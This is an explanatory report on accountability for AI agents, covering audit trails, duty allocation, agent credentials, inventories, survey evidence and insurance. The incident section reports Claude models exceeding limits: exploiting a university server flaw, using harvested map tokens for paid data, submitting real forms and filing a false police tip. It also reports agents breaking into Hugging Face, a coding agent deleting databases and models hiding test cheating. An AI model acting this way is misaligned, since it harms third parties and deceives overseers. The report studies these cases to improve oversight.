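| Layered audit trail | A basic layer records times, tools, software versions and approvals. A separate, encrypted layer holds the medical text, and the hospital opens it only after an incident | The basic layer can be revealing. A query to a cancer drug database suggests a diagnosis |
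| Selective disclosure | The hospital shows an investigator the weight, the dose and proof that neither has changed since | The disclosed facts, and the fact that other entries exist |
| Role-based access | The vendor's engineers see software errors without names, and the treating doctor sees the patient's file | Everything a role permits, to any curious employee or thief who has an account with that role |
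| Short retention | The hospital deletes routine records after 30 days and keeps those connected to a known incident | All records less than 30 days old, and any incident records for longer |

Selective disclosure requires some cryptography. When the agent reads the patient's weight, the software combines the value with a long random number and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the input changes. It stores the hash with an independent party. Later the hospital gives the investigator the weight and the random number, and the investigator recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. Without the random number, anyone who obtained the hash could find the weight by trying the few hundred plausible values.

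The method proves that the hospital has not altered the weight, but not that the weight was correct or that the hospital disclosed everything relevant. For example, the hospital might have left out a warning that the agent displayed and the doctor ignored. Someone other than the hospital therefore needs the power to demand further entries.

Deciding how long to keep records also involves a trade-off. Deleting them sooner reduces what a thief can steal, but if a patient's kidney damage takes three months to appear, the evidence may be gone. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that engineering alone cannot resolve these conflicts. Someone has to judge how much privacy to give up for how much accountability. They propose evaluating each method by whether developers, deployers, regulators, patients and courts can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.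 They do not report testing the methods on agents.

### A false police tip, found ten weeks later

Keeping records does not mean anyone will read them in time. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. The company listed four types of behaviour, including submitting forms and exploiting basic software flaws (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Anthropic described most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

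Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run the calculation there. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings that a local government's online map sends to every browser and used them to query the map's server for data that normally costs money.

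Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip after being assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. On 18 July, Claude used the form to tell the police that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they did not prohibit submitting forms.

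Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it because their system had marked it as spam. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

In this case, one company had trained the model, written its instructions and put it to work, so there was no supplier to blame. Anthropic also had the transcript, but it took 72 days for someone to look and find the tip, and another nine to tell the police. A rule on prompt notification could have shortened only those nine days. If Anthropic had deleted routine transcripts after 30 days, as in the hospital example, it would probably never have learned of the tip.

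Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic found the attempts in a review of transcripts it began in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic first reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests, which would not have included an exercise in filling out web pages. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a far larger search. A search that large depends on software set up to look for particular signs, and it could miss a polite message in a web form because the message doesn't look like an attack.

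Fortune reports that none of the organisations affected by the July break-ins had noticed them before Anthropic made contact. The wholesaler would probably not have noticed its leak either. If even the developer can miss an agent's actions for ten weeks, a deployer that sees only part of the records cannot be expected to find every incident alone.

Anthropic judged that these incidents had minimal real-world impact, which fits what is known about the tip. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that automatically detect and block such behaviour. After the cybersecurity incidents, it had already introduced a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.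 These measures address the delay more directly than better record-keeping would.

Anthropic has also accepted some outside scrutiny of the cybersecurity incidents. Under an initial eight-week agreement, it gives METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. METR can look for cases that Anthropic missed, which makes the company's account easier to check. On the day of the October disclosure, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with incidents involving their models.

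### Dividing duties along the supply chain

Jenkins and colleagues propose research on models for allocating responsibility. Such a model would identify everyone involved in an agent's work, the decisions and resources each party controls, and the evidence needed to assess its part in an incident. It would also state when a duty to monitor, intervene, compensate or repair passes from one party to another. For the purchasing agent, part of the result might look like this:

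| Duty | Party | Evidence to keep | When the duty changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop text in outside mail from triggering an export | Agent vendor | Test results and blocked tool calls | The wholesaler takes over for any connector it builds itself |
| Limit which customer records the agent can open | Wholesaler | Dated access settings | The vendor takes over if it hosts the customer database |
| Announce a new model version before it goes into use | Agent vendor | Version history and notices sent | The model developer must notify the vendor first |
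| Suspend the agent after an alarm | A named manager at the wholesaler | Times of the alarm and the response | The vendor steps in if nobody responds within 15 minutes |

Companies can already assign some of this responsibility with a RACI matrix, which Lee and colleagues mention. It records who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. Using one between companies is harder, because no company can assign work to another without its agreement. *Securing Agentic AI* advises organisations to distinguish the controls they can enforce themselves from those they must delegate and those they can only verify, for example through an audit. Buyers could then write the delegated duties into their contracts, along with audit trails and liability.

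A contract can assign responsibility clearly but to the wrong party. For example, a large vendor could make a small wholesaler responsible for preventing hijacking, even though the wholesaler cannot do so. Where possible, responsibility for a risk should go to the party that can control it. Whoever builds the software that combines tools should therefore be mainly responsible for preventing unsafe combinations. Roy Paz, who led LayerX's work on the Claude extensions, also wants a shared responsibility model, provided it makes clear who is responsible for each layer of security.

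The parties also need to know what the agent contains. Mallah proposes a mandatory bill of materials for agents, which would list the model, the software around it, and every tool and outside component, along with the origin, version and known vulnerabilities of each. A wholesaler could use this list to check whether its agent uses an MCP kit with the weakness OX Security found. The same submission recommends that every action be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. That would identify who has to explain the action, but several companies could still have contributed to the harm.

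Jenkins and colleagues also suggest agents that record their own actions, warn people before risky decisions and report their part in failures. This could speed up an investigation, but a hijacked agent's reports are unreliable. Attackers could make Copilot conceal the source of their instructions, and AISI found that models admitted cheating in tests less than half the time. Records from software outside the model should therefore take precedence over the agent's own report.

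Any allocation of responsibility will also go out of date. Jenkins and colleagues cite studies in which software documentation often became obsolete or inconsistent with the program it described, and giving an agent a new tool can change who controls what. Researchers could test an allocation by simulating a leak across a real supply chain and measuring how long the companies take to suspend the agent, gather the evidence and notify the affected people. Repeating the drill after the agent gains a new tool would show whether the allocation still works.

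## Keeping track of agents inside an organisation

A company can suspend an agent after an alarm only if it knows the agent exists. A deployer has to know which agents are running, who owns each one, what each can access and how to stop it. The owner is the person who is responsible for an agent's purpose and can change its access. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that many organisations struggle to say how many agents they run, who owns them, what data they touch or which they have approved.

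### Unsanctioned, over-privileged and ownerless agents

An unsanctioned agent is one that someone uses for work without the organisation's approval. A salesperson at the wholesaler might connect a personal assistant to the company mailbox to sort enquiries. The IT department would not have limited what the assistant can read, and would not think to check it when researchers publish a flaw in that product.

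The purchasing agent is an approved agent with too much access. The company bought it, a clerk supervises it and IT can look up its permissions. The company only has to restrict what the agent can open. Searching the network for hidden software would not help, because the company already knows about the agent.

An approved agent can also lose its owner. Suppose an employee sets up an agent to chase late deliveries and then moves to another department. The agent keeps running and sends its alerts to a mailbox nobody reads. Its permissions may have been reasonable when IT approved them, but nobody now knows whether the company still needs the agent, and an administrator will hesitate to switch it off because deliveries may depend on it.

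### Borrowed logins and long-lived keys

Every request to a company's systems must include proof of who is making it. An agent may use an employee's login, as a browser agent does when a purchasing clerk has already signed in, or it may hold an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request.

When an agent uses a clerk's login, the customer database logs that the clerk opened 4,000 records at 2.14 p.m., and an investigator cannot tell from that entry whether the clerk or the agent opened them. The agent can also see everything the clerk can, including records that have nothing to do with purchasing. IT may have to lock the clerk out too to be sure of stopping the agent.

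A program's API key often stays valid until someone cancels it. A copy that a developer left in a backup in January may still work in November, long after the task that required it has ended. If several programs share the key, cancelling it breaks all of them. TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* (2026) says the most common failure is developers giving agents highly privileged keys to make integration easier, but it offers no data for that ranking.

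The alternative is to give the agent an identity of its own and issue access one task at a time:

1. The wholesaler registers the purchasing agent under its own name and records an owner.
2. When the clerk assigns an order, the agent's software asks an authorisation service for access to that order.
3. The service checks that the agent may do this kind of work and that the clerk may delegate it.
4. It issues a token, a temporary credential that names the agent, the clerk, the permitted action and an expiry time five minutes away.
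5. The database checks the token, returns one delivery address and logs both names.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls the goal "zero standing privilege", meaning that the agent has no access between tasks. The logs record the agent's actions separately from the clerk's, and IT can disable one without the other. A thief who copies a token has at most five minutes to use it.

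The expiry time does little against hijacking, however, because a hijacked agent can misuse its token immediately. The coding agent that deleted a developer's working files took less than two minutes. In the purchasing example, the token's narrow scope matters more than its short life, because the token gives access to only one address.

Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that a series of individually authorised steps can have a result that nobody approved. An agent allowed to request only one address at a time can still collect much of the customer file by going through 10,000 old orders. The authorisation service therefore also has to refuse requests that match no open order.

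### Why older systems get in the way

Companies built their identity systems around people, typically creating an account when someone joins and closing it when they leave. An agent has no departure date, so nothing prompts anyone to close its account. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that these systems cannot evaluate combinations of tools and permissions as an agent's task unfolds, or limit the agent's access to the data that task needs.

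The wholesaler's customer database might allow only full access or none. The company could put a gateway in front of it, which would hold the old key, accept the new tokens and pass on only permitted requests. Someone would have to build the gateway, close off every direct route to the database and protect the gateway, because anyone who broke into it would have the old key.

Agents on an employee's own computer have a similar problem, because they depend on the operating system's permissions, which do not allow fine-grained control (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). That paper, an interview and survey study of software practitioners, also found that interviewees wanted to see more clearly what an agent had done and to have more say over what it may do. Rival proposals for agent identity standards give a company another reason to wait, since it may have to rebuild whatever it adopts early.

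Much of this backlog is older than AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka say machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, but their count of machine identities includes service accounts, automated workflows and other ordinary software.

### Where the survey figures come from

Most estimates of how well organisations track their agents come from companies that sell tracking tools, and the figures tend to change as others repeat them.

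One widely repeated figure is that 21% of executives have complete visibility into what agents are allowed to do, which tools they use and which data they access. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* cites it from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which drew on input from more than 40 security executives. The figure probably originated with the security company Akto, because Digital Commerce 360 (2025) had earlier described an Akto survey in almost the same words. But Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) makes a narrower claim, that 21% of organisations had a "fully maintained, up-to-date inventory" of agents and their MCP connections. An inventory is not the same as visibility, since a company can list all its agents without knowing what they do, or monitor its most important agents closely without a complete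 list.

Akto, which sells software that discovers agents, gives the number of respondents as "100+", which Digital Commerce 360 reported as "hundreds". Even with a random sample of 100, a result of 21% could reflect a true share from about 13% to 29%. A vendor's survey is also likely to attract people who already worry about the problem.

The second figure comes from Cisco, which sells networking and security products. Its blog post on the *State of AI Security 2026* reports that 83% of surveyed organisations planned to deploy agents, but only 29% felt "truly ready to leverage these technologies securely". Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* paraphrased the quoted phrase as being prepared to secure the deployments. Cisco's post doesn't describe the sample or give the survey question.

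The 83% also appears in Cisco's *The Most AI-ready Companies Outpace Peers in the Race to Value* (2025), which reports on a survey of 8,000 senior IT and business leaders at organisations with more than 500 employees. Of these, 31% said they were fully equipped to control and secure agents, while 29% had integrated AI into their security and identity systems. So it is unclear where the 29% readiness figure comes from, although 31% would support much the same conclusion.

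Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* gives a different 29% figure, for the share of employees who have used unsanctioned agents for work. Microsoft attributes it to a survey of 1,725 data security leaders at companies with at least 500 employees. The figure is at best these leaders' estimate of other people's behaviour. The survey's report, Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), includes neither the figure nor the question behind it. TechTarget nonetheless tells readers that "29% of your employees" already use such agents to bypass governance.

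Microsoft states that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents. The figure comes from usage data, which is better evidence than opinion, but an agent counts as active if it ran or answered someone at least once in 28 days. Microsoft also sells a product for managing agents.

Answers about how well organisations track their agents also depend on the question asked. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility of agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half were confident and had also found unknown agents. A good search can turn up unknown agents, so the 82% does not prove that oversight was poor. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write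 the questions.

Asking workers about their own behaviour avoids the weakness in Microsoft's method. Okta, which sells identity management, asked in *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) whether people had ever given "an AI tool or AI agent" access to particular kinds of information, but that wording does not distinguish chatbots from autonomous agents.

Surveys like these show that many security leaders doubt their own oversight, but the surveys cannot establish what share of organisations have hidden agents or how much harm those agents do.

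### Official and academic evidence

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) uses a representative sample and was not produced by a vendor, but it covers AI in general rather than agents specifically. According to the survey, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI between August and December 2025. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage the risks, which is about 7% of all businesses. Some of the other 76% were only considering AI, so they had no AI risks to manage yet.

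Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, looked for unsanctioned AI use by interviewing 32 senior people at 27 communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026 (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, 2026). All but one organisation reported unapproved use, and one interviewee estimated that 80% to 90% of people used AI this way. This use involved people typing into public chatbots, and the interviews produced no evidence of unsanctioned agents.

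That result is useful for checking the vendors' warnings, but it has two limits. Energy and water companies are more cautious than most, and senior managers can report only what they know about, which may not include an agent on an employee's laptop. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practices among frontline staff.

### Skill, attention or authority

Companies may fail to track agents because they lack skilled people. In a survey by Cisco (2025), 45% of respondents thought their organisation had the resources and expertise for comprehensive AI security assessments. *Cybersecurity readiness stays low as AI attacks increase* (BetaNews) reports that 86% of respondents considered the shortage of security professionals a major challenge.

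Inattention is a less convincing explanation, at least for large companies. In a survey of 650 chief information security officers reported in Cisco's *Agentic AI Takes Center Stage in CISOs' Path to Digital Resilience* (2026), nearly all said they were now responsible for AI governance.

A rival explanation is that security teams know about the problem but cannot make other departments change. The evidence is suggestive and third-hand. Cobo, a company that sells a wallet product for agents, cites a news report on an IBM study of 2,000 technology executives. About two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% of respondents said teams deployed technology faster than IT could track it. But executives may lack control because an outside vendor runs the agent, rather than because another department overrules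 them, and a security team may fall behind because it lacks staff rather than authority.

Drawing on AWS interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some companies still use approval procedures meant for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. Reviewers at these companies had the authority to refuse projects, but lost track of them because they took too long to decide. AWS benefits when customers approve projects faster, but the explanation is plausible.

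The Australian interviews also suggest that the problem is not simply a lack of skill. Administrators with elevated permissions, who rarely lack technical knowledge, were among those using unapproved AI. The only organisation that reported no unapproved use had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively, which required authority as well as technology.

The explanation probably depends on the size of the company. A firm of eight people has no security team for the sales department to overrule, so a lack of knowledge and time matters most. Large companies employ specialists, who are more likely to be stopped by a lack of authority or a slow procedure. A survey could separate these explanations by asking security teams how many agents they tried to restrict in the past year, how many they did restrict, and who or what prevented them from restricting the rest.

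### Inventories, owners and staged permissions

Microsoft proposes a central registry of all agents, including unsanctioned ones, from which a company can restrict or quarantine them. For the purchasing agent, an entry might contain:

| Entry | Example | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare quotations and place orders | Refuse access that serves no such purpose |
| Owner and deputy | Head of purchasing; IT manager | Reach someone who can decide during an alarm |
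| Access | One address per order; email to approved suppliers | Estimate the damage from a hijacking |
| Credentials | Five-minute tokens from the authorisation service | Know what to cancel |
| Way to stop it | Disable the agent's account; last tested in March | Suspend the agent without locking out the clerk |
| Review date | 1 June, or when the owner changes jobs | Retire an agent that nobody needs |

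To fill the registry, an organisation has to search for its agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a detector for unsanctioned agents on company computers, lists several commercial methods. Some products classify AI services in the cloud, others follow sensitive data into AI applications, and recent security software recognises particular agents by name on employees' machines. Software that recognises agents by name will miss one that an employee wrote. A registry of company accounts would also have helped little with the leaked screenshots, because most were under developers' personal usernames.

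Naming an owner for each agent works only if a company reassigns the agent when its owner leaves or changes roles. The company could have its personnel system list a departing employee's agents, and suspend any that have no new owner within a week. The suspension may interrupt useful work, but it forces someone to decide whether the agent is still needed.

Markovic reports that AWS compares its plan for widening an agent's freedom in stages to "probation for a new hire". But months of good work, while they show that an agent is competent, reveal very little about how it would respond to its first attack. The wholesaler let its agent send email after such a trouble-free period. A company should therefore also test how an agent responds to attacks before widening its access.

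Sorting agents by risk could shorten the delays that lead teams to stop seeking approval. The Brazilian bank Bradesco asks whether a use involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers has a set risk level and set controls. An agent that summarises public price lists could then get approval in a day, leaving reviewers more time for one that opens customer records.

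There is little evidence that any of this reduces incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory on trustworthy AI and contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing's research, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates between organisations with specific technical controls and those with broader governance. Nancy Wang of 1Password, which sells credential management, argues that short-lived credentials and least privilege limited the damage from break-ins to cloud systems. That experience is a good reason to expect a benefit with agents, though it comes from other software. A faulty update to conventional security software caused the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, so the outage is not evidence about AI agents, although Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute its losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion to an "ungoverned automated agent".

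A large company could produce better evidence by introducing an inventory of agents and task-limited credentials in some departments before others. Researchers could plant harmless test agents in each department, then measure how many the security team finds and how long it takes to cut off their access. Counting reported incidents would be misleading, because departments that can see their agents will at first report more incidents.

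## Who pays for protection and who bears the losses

Finding and restricting agents costs money, and the party that pays may not be the one that benefits. Economists have three explanations for why firms spend too little on protection, and each implies a different remedy.

### Externality, hidden quality and moral hazard

An externality is a side effect of a transaction on people outside it. The vendor earns a fee for the purchasing agent and the wholesaler saves staff time, but the wholesaler's customers bear much of the loss if their records leak. *Information Security Economics* cites an early comparison with air pollution, in which the owner of an insecure computer, like someone burning coal, does not bear the full costs.

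Cash machines provide some evidence that security depends on who bears the losses. According to Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), when a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is based on real losses.

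When quality is hidden, buyers cannot tell a good product from a bad one before they pay. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that this can destroy a market. In one version of the model, the values owners place on their used cars are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at 1.5 times as much as its owner does. Every sale could therefore benefit both sides. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 0.75*p* to a buyer. Because 0.75*p* is less than *p*, nobody buys at any price.

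Agent vendors face a version of this problem. Adding a list of approved recipients raises a vendor's costs, but wholesalers who cannot see the difference will not pay more for it. The problem is milder than in Akerlof's model, which assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. An agent vendor knows whether it built the list, but it may not know how its product would fare against a new attack.

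Moral hazard arises when a party takes less care because someone else has agreed to pay for the damage. If the wholesaler's insurance covers leaks in full, the directors have less reason to restrict what the agent can open. Unlike the customers, the insurer accepted the risk in return for a premium, but it cannot watch how the wholesaler behaves afterwards.

Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. If wholesalers could see exactly how secure each agent was, customers would still bear losses they never agreed to. If wholesalers had to compensate customers in full, they would still struggle to pick a secure agent. And if insurance then reimbursed the wholesalers, they might stop checking the agent's access.

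### An invented example

Suppose a vendor has sold its purchasing agent to several hundred wholesalers. A better design would cost the vendor $1 million a year and prevent leaks that would cause an average of $2.5 million in losses a year. The vendor bears 10% of these losses through refunds and lost sales, the wholesalers 35% and their customers 55%. These figures are invented.

The better design would cost the vendor $1 million and prevent $2.5 million in losses, for a net gain of $1.5 million. But the vendor bears 10% of the losses, so it would save only $0.25 million and therefore declines. It would gain from the design only if it bore more than 40% of the losses. This threshold is the cost of protection divided by the losses it prevents, so cheaper controls lower it. If the design cost $200,000, the threshold would be 8% and the vendor would adopt it without outside pressure.

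| Change | Vendor's gain from protection | Equivalent share of losses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 million | 10% | Declines |
| Liability: customers recover half their losses from the vendor | $0.94 million | 37.5% | Declines |
| Liability: customers recover all their losses from the vendor | $1.63 million | 65% | Acts |
| Contract: the vendor reimburses wholesalers in full | $1.13 million | 45% | Acts |
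| Contract: the vendor reimburses a fifth of wholesalers' losses | $0.43 million | 17% | Declines |
| Full liability to customers, which an insurer covers for a flat premium | $0.25 million | 10% | Declines |
| The same insurance, with $1 million off the premium for the better design | $1.25 million | 50% | Acts |
| Buyers' demands: the design brings in $0.8 million of extra profit | $1.05 million | 42% | Acts |

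A liability rule can still encourage an insured vendor to take precautions, but only if the vendor's insurance premium reflects them. Demand from buyers can also encourage precautions, although it does not shift any losses to the vendor.

The wholesalers would not pay for the design alone, because it would save them only $0.88 million. It would save their customers $1.38 million, but these are thousands of people who have never heard of the agent and cannot pool their money to protect themselves. The vendor and the wholesalers together bear 45% of the losses, so they could agree on higher fees in return for the design. But the wholesalers could not easily check the design they were paying for, which could prevent the agreement even though both sides would gain.

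Making the vendor pay for all losses also has a drawback. Wholesalers decide which records the agent can open, and full reimbursement would weaken their incentive to restrict its access. A deductible would preserve some of that incentive by leaving wholesalers to pay part of each loss themselves.

### Does competition make vendors release agents too early?

Competition could make the vendor's decision worse. The argument has four premises:

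1. Companies that sell an agent early gain a lasting advantage.
2. Protection delays the product or makes it less attractive.
3. Buyers cannot recognise the safer product, so they will not wait or pay more for it.
4. The vendor bears only a small part of the losses.

If all four hold, a vendor that waits until its agent is secure loses customers to one that doesn't, and cannot win them back later.

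Anderson argues that early entry is an advantage in operating systems and other software. A popular product attracts compatible products, and customers who have built their work around it find it expensive to leave. He therefore considers it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, likewise describes AI developers as being in a "winner-take-most race", but presents no measurements. The size of the advantage for agents remains unclear. Shared standards such as MCP may reduce it, because a wholesaler can connect another developer's agent to the same tools.

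The IBM developers named engineering costs, lost performance and time pressure among their obstacles to adding controls, which is direct evidence for the second premise.

The evidence for the other two premises is partial. Buyers find it hard to compare finished agents because published safety information has large gaps, although they can now compare how often attacks succeed against many of the underlying models. Contracts show how vendors limit their liability, but not what share of losses vendors bear.

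The main counterargument is that neglecting security costs sales because business customers refuse insecure agents. Hayum and colleagues expect organisations to be wary of agents that read material from strangers, unless they can contain the damage or tolerate the risk. They give reasons for this view but no survey figures. Companies have some reason to be careful. In an EY survey that Help Net Security cites, 64% of companies with an annual turnover of at least $1 billion had each lost more than $1 million to AI failures. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it does not show how much they lost because of agents.

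Developers also spend money on defences. Several helped fund the prizes in the 2025 hacking competition, and Anthropic's models have since become much harder to hijack. This suggests that competition does not force every company to neglect security. It does not show that developers spend enough, however, and companies whose models fail far more often still sell them.

Competition probably does the least damage when a failure is visible and harms a paying client. The IBM developers gave more weight to such failures than to wider harms. Competition gives vendors much less reason to prevent a leak that the wholesaler may never notice and that harms people who are not the vendor's customers.

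### What vendors' terms say about losses

Standard contracts leave most of a large loss with the customer. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. The report describes Anthropic's terms as comparable and cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that such contracts typically include no performance warranty.

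If the purchasing agent's vendor used the same kind of clause, a wholesaler that pays $24,000 a year and loses $600,000 in a leak could recover at most $24,000, or 4% of its loss. The vendor would owe no more for a leak of a million records than for one that just reached the cap, so the contract would give it little reason to prevent the worst leaks.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google cover customers against intellectual property claims, according to CSIS. This coverage does not extend to regulatory penalties, AI-driven cyberattacks or harm from an agent's autonomous actions.

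Without a cap on its liability, a developer would have to charge careful customers for the losses of reckless ones, because it does not know what each customer will connect to the model. A cap also gives deployers a reason to restrict their agents. These justifications are weaker when the deployer has no practical way to restrict the agent, or no alternative supplier. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other vendors, because few companies offer the most capable models. Small companies have even less bargaining power.

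People outside the contract have no agreed terms. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, the two companies had no contract, according to CSIS. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed to this when CSIS published its report. The wholesaler's customers would be in a similar position, but without Hugging Face's prominence. The law might still give them a claim even without a contract.

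### Exclusions and gaps in ordinary insurance

Many existing insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI losses, an ambiguity that insurers call "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report, argues that insurers have largely not priced their exposure to agents. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, by Rosanes, says more than 90% of that exposure may be in conventional policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, produced the July report with co-authors from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC would benefit if buyers concluded that their existing cover was inadequate.

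Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI explicitly. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. The broadest removes general liability coverage for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers models that are trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition would probably include an agent built on a language model.

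By 31 July 2026, insurers had filed 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. These are filings with regulators, so they do not show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion but told regulators it had no current plans to use it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects rapid adoption but notes that strict exclusions could make an insurer's policies harder to sell.

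The wholesaler would normally claim for a data leak under a cyber policy. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) found that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it. But cyber policies usually require a security event such as unauthorised access, and an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it.

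Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* illustrates this with PocketOS, a software company whose coding agent deleted its live databases in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent used a valid credential with too many permissions, and no attacker was involved, so a cyber policy might not pay. The wholesaler's leak is less clear-cut, because a criminal planned it but the agent sent the file from an authorised account.

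Even a policy that covers AI may pay only part of the loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber insurance that could claim only $500,000 for an AI incident. Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure harms many customers. Insurance works by spreading losses that mostly occur independently, but one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

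### Dedicated cover and certification

There is now a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. CSIS lists limits of up to $25 million per customer from Armilla and $50 million from AIUC. The large insurer Munich Re offers a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. That would help with an agent that orders the wrong goods, but a hijacked agent might leak records with no drop in its measured accuracy. An add-on from AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use someone else's service, so it would exclude the wholesaler.

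These insurers want evidence before they accept a customer. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities and assesses the customer's risk management. AIUC requires certification against AIUC-1, its standard for agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. Such checks are not yet normal across the industry. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, one practitioner said he could not confirm that AI governance was a standard criterion for cover.

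A certificate that a company needs to get insurance may be more credible than one a vendor buys. Anderson criticised the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, because vendors paid the evaluators and could choose the most lenient one. An insurer that relies on a lax certificate has to pay the resulting claims, but it also earns premiums from certified companies, so it may accept weak evidence while claims remain rare.

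Insurers need such evidence partly because customers differ in ways insurers cannot see. Akerlof noted that raising the price of medical insurance drives away healthy people first, which leaves the insurer with a costlier group. AI insurers could face this problem, called adverse selection, if companies with the most dangerous agents are the most eager to buy. The usual checks on applicants may not help much. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to insurers, reviewed 357 public AI incidents and judged that no standard cyber control, such as patching or a second login step, would have helped in 329 of them. The incidents include invented legal citations and biased outputs as well as agent failures.

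It is disputed whether insurance would make agents safer. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Insurers may also have financed further attacks by reimbursing ransom payments.

Trout accepts that insurance creates moral hazard, but argues that it can still reduce harm when the insured already had too little reason to take care. Insurance can't make a vendor that bears only 10% of losses much less careful, and an insurer that must pay the vendor's liability claims could require a better design. Trout adds that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and require specific controls. Trout works for AIUC, though he completed the research behind this argument before joining.

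The argument holds only if someone can make the vendor pay. If the wholesaler's customers have no enforceable claim, an insurer that covers only the vendor's liability saves little by preventing their losses. It may even save more by spending on lawyers than on security. Trout describes cyber insurers that supplied lawyers who, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company. This lowers the insurer's risk but also keeps the company from learning how to prevent the next incident.

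### The cost to small developers

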